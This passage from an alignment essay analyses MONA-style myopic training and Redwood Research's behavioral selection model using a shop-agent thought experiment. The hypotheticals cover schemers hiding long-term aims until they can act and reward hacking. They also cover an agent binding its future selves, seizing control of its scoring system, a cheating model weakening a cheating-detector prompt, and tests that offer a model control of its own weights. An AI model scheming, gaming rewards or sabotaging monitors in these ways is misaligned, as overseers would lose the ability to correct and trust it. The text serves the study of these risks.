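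The first reason is the weaker one for MONA. Christiano's Arthur would also spend its time predicting what Hugh will say, so a habit of looking ahead doesn't imply a long-term aim. Carlsmith offers this reason as a plausible guess and cites no experiment that measures the effect. The second reason is harder to answer because it follows from a deliberate feature of MONA. Keeping outcomes out of the reward removes the incentive for a multi-step reward hack, but it also removes evidence that would distinguish a good long-term goal from a bad one.

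### Work that needs no long-term goal

Even if long-range approval brings this risk, Carlsmith expects developers to face strong pressure to give AI systems long-term aims. People want these systems to help with long-term projects and to avoid causing harm in the distant future. A developer who trains a chatbot on single conversations still wants it to refuse to help build a bomb that won't go off for ten years.

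He still thinks that much useful work, including much AI safety research, needs only short-term goals. A model can draft a research paper under supervision, look for bugs in a codebase or run a short security test without long-term goals.

He makes a bolder claim using the example of someone who wants to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but has no idea how. She asks an AI system for a plan and then, as events unfold, for the next steps. The system cares only about the reward she gives for the steps it has just proposed, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. He argues that if she can recognize good steps that she couldn't have thought of herself, the system's best strategy is to propose steps that actually lead to the money.

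This system is a clear case of inherited foresight. It plans a year ahead only because she rewards plans that do so. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as a series of separate agents, each with a very short-term aim. He points out that its mistakes should be less dangerous. If it can fool her, she gets plans that look good and don't work, but those plans aren't optimized to help AI systems take over.

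He lists several worries that he considers fair. The most important tasks may be too hard for people to check even the individual steps. A capable short-term planner may be easy to turn into a long-term one. Training directly for long-term goals may work better, in which case competitors will do it. Developers may also lack enough control over a model's goals to give it only short-term ones. This last worry matters most here because the example assumes that developers have that control. It shows how useful an agent with inherited foresight would be, but gives no reason to think that rewarding good steps would produce one.

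### Motives that earn equal approval

The behavioral selection model, which researchers at Redwood Research set out in late 2025, gives a way to compare the candidates. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, explains the central question, which is whether the actions a given motive leads to in training would help that motive survive and still steer the model when people use it.

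Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes three families of motives that do equally well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that they could get later if they were selected. *Kludges* are collections of rules and impulses that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Carlsmith's employee, who works to increase the company's profit and gets good reviews as a result, is a fourth candidate.

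In the shop, these become an agent that follows standing rules, one that wants the owner's approval now, one that wants the shop's long-run profit, and one that wants something unrelated and behaves well until it can get it. With a wise owner, all four restock and earn a reward of 8. Reward therefore can't explain why one would emerge rather than another, so Redwood Research looks at other properties.

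One property is simplicity. A single aim that applies everywhere gets reinforced in every situation, while a rule about restocking gets reinforced only when shelves are low. This favours the three agents with aims over the one with rules. The other property is how much unnecessary reasoning a motive requires. A schemer needs the extra thought that it should seek approval only as long as this serves its real aim. Training never gives it a reason to stop seeking approval, so this unused condition may disappear, leaving an agent that just wants approval.

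By these criteria, the agent that wants profit also does well. It has a single aim and doesn't need to reason about being selected. But it loses reward when the owner is wrong and it knows better, so how it compares with the approval-seeker depends largely on how often that happens in training.

Redwood Research says that approval-seekers are far from certain to emerge, and that some training techniques can help well-intended motives score nearly as highly as approval-seeking. It expects real models to have mixed motives with blurred boundaries. Its later post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, which fits the experiments on o3 and its graders.

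### Wanting this approval, or all of it

An agent that wants approval might want it for the current step, for the whole task, or for every copy of itself, and MONA should affect which of these it wants.

Redwood Research distinguishes an agent that wants reward for the whole episode from a *return-on-the-action seeker*, which wants the strongest reinforcement for its current action. Developers usually train language models with one reward at the end of the task, which reinforces every action equally, so the two agents behave alike. MONA scores each action separately, so they behave differently.

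Suppose the shop agent could spend today flattering its owner. This earns 7 today, where restocking would earn 8, but it puts her in such a good mood that tomorrow's work earns 10 instead of 8. An agent that wants the most approval over both days flatters her, since 17 is more than 16. One-step training rewards the flattery with only 7, less than the 8 it would give for restocking, and credits the 10 to tomorrow's action. It therefore favours an agent that cares only about today's score. Redwood Research says that MONA favours return-on-the-action seekers over agents that seek reward across the episode. It adds in a footnote that MONA might produce neither, and could produce a kludge.

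It argues that the narrower aim is safer, because an agent would find it nearly impossible to take over the world in a single action. To keep such an agent competitive, it suggests that developers could tell the agent after training that approval no longer counts and that every action will be scored on the final result. The agent would then do best at each step by choosing an action that works with the others towards that result. But this would give up what MONA's designers wanted from approval, since an action that sets up a reward hack would again earn the same score as the hack.

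The wider aims have some advantages too. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a forum post from March 2026, points out that the text models learn from refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. A model that starts to want reward may therefore want it for all its copies. When asked to write a prompt for detecting cheating, one model that had learned to cheat reasoned about how to subtly weaken the prompt, although nobody would use the detector on that episode. The experimenters had built the model to cheat, so its behavior is weak evidence about ordinary training.

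Such an agent loses reward whenever it helps another episode in a way that hurts its own. The post gives the example of a model that gets a separate reward for confessing how it cheated on an earlier task. If it hides the cheating to help the earlier episode, it gets a low reward for the confession. In ordinary training, episodes often don't affect each other, so these conflicts may be rare. MONA treats every step as an episode, and each step affects the next, so conflicts should be more common unless the overseer's approval of each step already includes its value to later steps.

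For models in the near future that want reward, the post tentatively estimates a 55 per cent chance that they want it only on the current episode. It estimates a 25 per cent chance that they want it beyond the episode and protect that aim by hiding it in training, and a 20 per cent chance that they want it beyond the episode but don't protect the aim. These are one team's judgments about ordinary reinforcement learning.

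### A step that binds the later steps

MONA's designers warn in a blog post that there are "no guarantees" it rules out long-horizon goals, partly because an agent with its own goals might choose a step that commits its future selves to them.

Farquhar and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning gives the agent no incentive to do this, but they worry that the kind of agent that does well in other respects might also think it a great idea. They believe developers can shape how an AI system relates to its future selves more precisely than anyone can with people.

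The shop example shows why the lack of an incentive isn't much protection. Suppose that while the owner still wants a thriving shop, the agent can sign a one-year or a ten-year lease, and she approves of both equally. An agent that wants the shop to survive her retirement signs for ten years. It loses no approval, so training does nothing to discourage the choice, and by the time she changes her mind the shop is hard to close. In the earlier version of the test, the agent revealed its aim by defying her. Here it acts on the aim while they still agree, so an observer would have no reason to notice.

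A commenter on the blog post compared a MONA agent to a standard economic model of society, in which each generation maximizes its own welfare. A generation can predict what later ones will do without valuing their welfare. It may want to constrain later generations, or to stop them from constraining the ones after them. One of the designers replied that they hoped for little conflict between steps, since the overseer is supposed to reward each step for enabling long-term plans, but that conflict could arise if she does this badly enough.

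Conflict between steps might make it harder for an agent to seize control of the scoring system, but Redwood Research takes little comfort from this. If each step cares only about its own score, an early step that helps to seize control has to trust a later step to reward it. Redwood Research compares this to *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a thought experiment in which a stranded man promises to pay a driver once they reach town, but has no reason to pay after he arrives. Reinforcement learning should in theory favour agents that don't pay. But an agent that controlled the scoring system would give up almost nothing by rewarding the earlier step, so even a slight regard for its past selves would be enough to make it do so.

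### From short tasks to long ones

A developer may train a model on tasks that take minutes and then use it for projects that take months. Ngo and Christiano argued in a comment thread about what such a model would be trying to do on the longer projects.

Ngo and Christiano agreed that a model might learn something broader than its tasks. A model trained to follow instructions could learn to follow them as people intend, or to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly. Ngo thought following instructions was more natural to learn early in training, when the model knows little about its overseer and may not even have a concept of reward. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people label and evaluate their work, and could build simple models of the process that oversees them.

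They also disagreed about how much training on long tasks could achieve. Ngo expected it to be useful only for agents that already had robust motivations, because other agents would rarely earn a reward that comes at the end of a long project. He therefore thought it would do little to change an agent's motives. Christiano gave the example of a system trained to predict one day ahead that then has to predict 10 or 100 days ahead. He expected it to do badly at first but improve greatly with moderate further training. He didn't see why it would need robust motivations, and thought that if it had any, they would most likely be to predict accurately.

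Christiano suggested that many models that succeed over longer periods would pursue goals closely related to their short-term ones. Ngo replied that the goals people intend are also closely related to the short-term ones, so this doesn't settle whether a model carries over its obedience or its pursuit of high scores.

Christiano's deeper concern was that nobody could tell which outcome they had got, since under either of the bad outcomes he had in mind, the model would behave in ways that look good over long periods. Ngo thought people would put far more effort into judging a deployed system than into judging any single training example, perhaps with whole academic fields studying its effects. He argued that the more these evaluations differ from training, the fewer bad motives would lead a model to do well on both. A desire for high ratings could be one, but only if it were quite specific.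 Christiano put the chance of a good outcome, if people really try, at no less than 25 or 50 per cent and no more than 50 or 75 per cent. He was more optimistic about a series of short hops, in which each model generalizes well enough to help train a slightly smarter one.

MONA avoids some of this problem, because the overseer can keep scoring each step of a long project. But the long-term results don't affect those scores, so she still has to predict them. Following Ngo's point about evaluation, she can keep the real results out of training and still use them to check the agent afterwards. But as Christiano's concern suggests, she couldn't tell from good results why the agent behaved well. She would learn more by changing the agent's beliefs about her, as in the experiments on o3, and she wouldn't have to wait for a project to end.

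### Telling the motives apart

The case of the shop that closes distinguishes some of the four agents, but a schemer that thinks the owner could retrain it sells everything, just as the approval-seeker does. Further observations can tell them apart. The table assumes that each agent has only one motive, and that it knows and believes what the experimenters tell it.

| What happens | Follows standing rules | Wants approval now | Wants the shop's long-run profit | Wants something else, behaves well for now |
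|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner decides to close the shop | restocks | sells everything | extends the lease | sells everything |
| She favours a supplier that the agent knows will ruin the shop | does whatever its rules imply | uses the supplier | refuses | uses the supplier |
| Experimenters let an isolated copy set its own score | runs the shop as usual | sets the score to the maximum | runs the shop as usual | runs the shop as usual |
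| Nobody can score or retrain it any longer | restocks | hard to predict | works for profit | pursues its other aim |

The third row is what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training in a sealed container, and see what it does. A model that cares only about its current reward has no reason to refuse, even if it expects the developers to discard it afterwards. A schemer refuses because it wants the developers to keep it. It is hard to get the model to believe the offer, since it may suspect that the developers will interrupt and retrain it. If they do train it on the result, it may learn to distrust such offers.

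In the last row, the approval-seeker is hard to predict. It might treat every situation as possible training, whatever the evidence to the contrary, and keep seeking approval, or it might act on any other motives it has once it believes training is over. This case would expose a schemer most directly, but it is the hardest to set up safely. If the experimenter really gave up control, she couldn't correct what she found. If she only pretended to, the test would depend on the agent believing her.

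Mixed motives would make all these results harder to interpret. Redwood Research thinks an agent that mostly wants reward but has a slight long-term aim would still take the large immediate reward in an honest test, and so look like a pure reward-seeker. Yet even that slight aim could plausibly lead it to undermine its developers substantially, since it could do so in some ways without giving up much reward. The aim could also grow stronger. If the agent thinks about its own goals while it works, the long-term ones seem somewhat likely to prevail, because an aim like "maximize current reward" gives it less reason to preserve that aim for the future. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the model leaves out this kind of reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of an AI system's motives. Agents with long-lasting memories could also pass motives to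 one another through their notes, so a developer who ran these tests only before release would miss any aim that developed afterwards.
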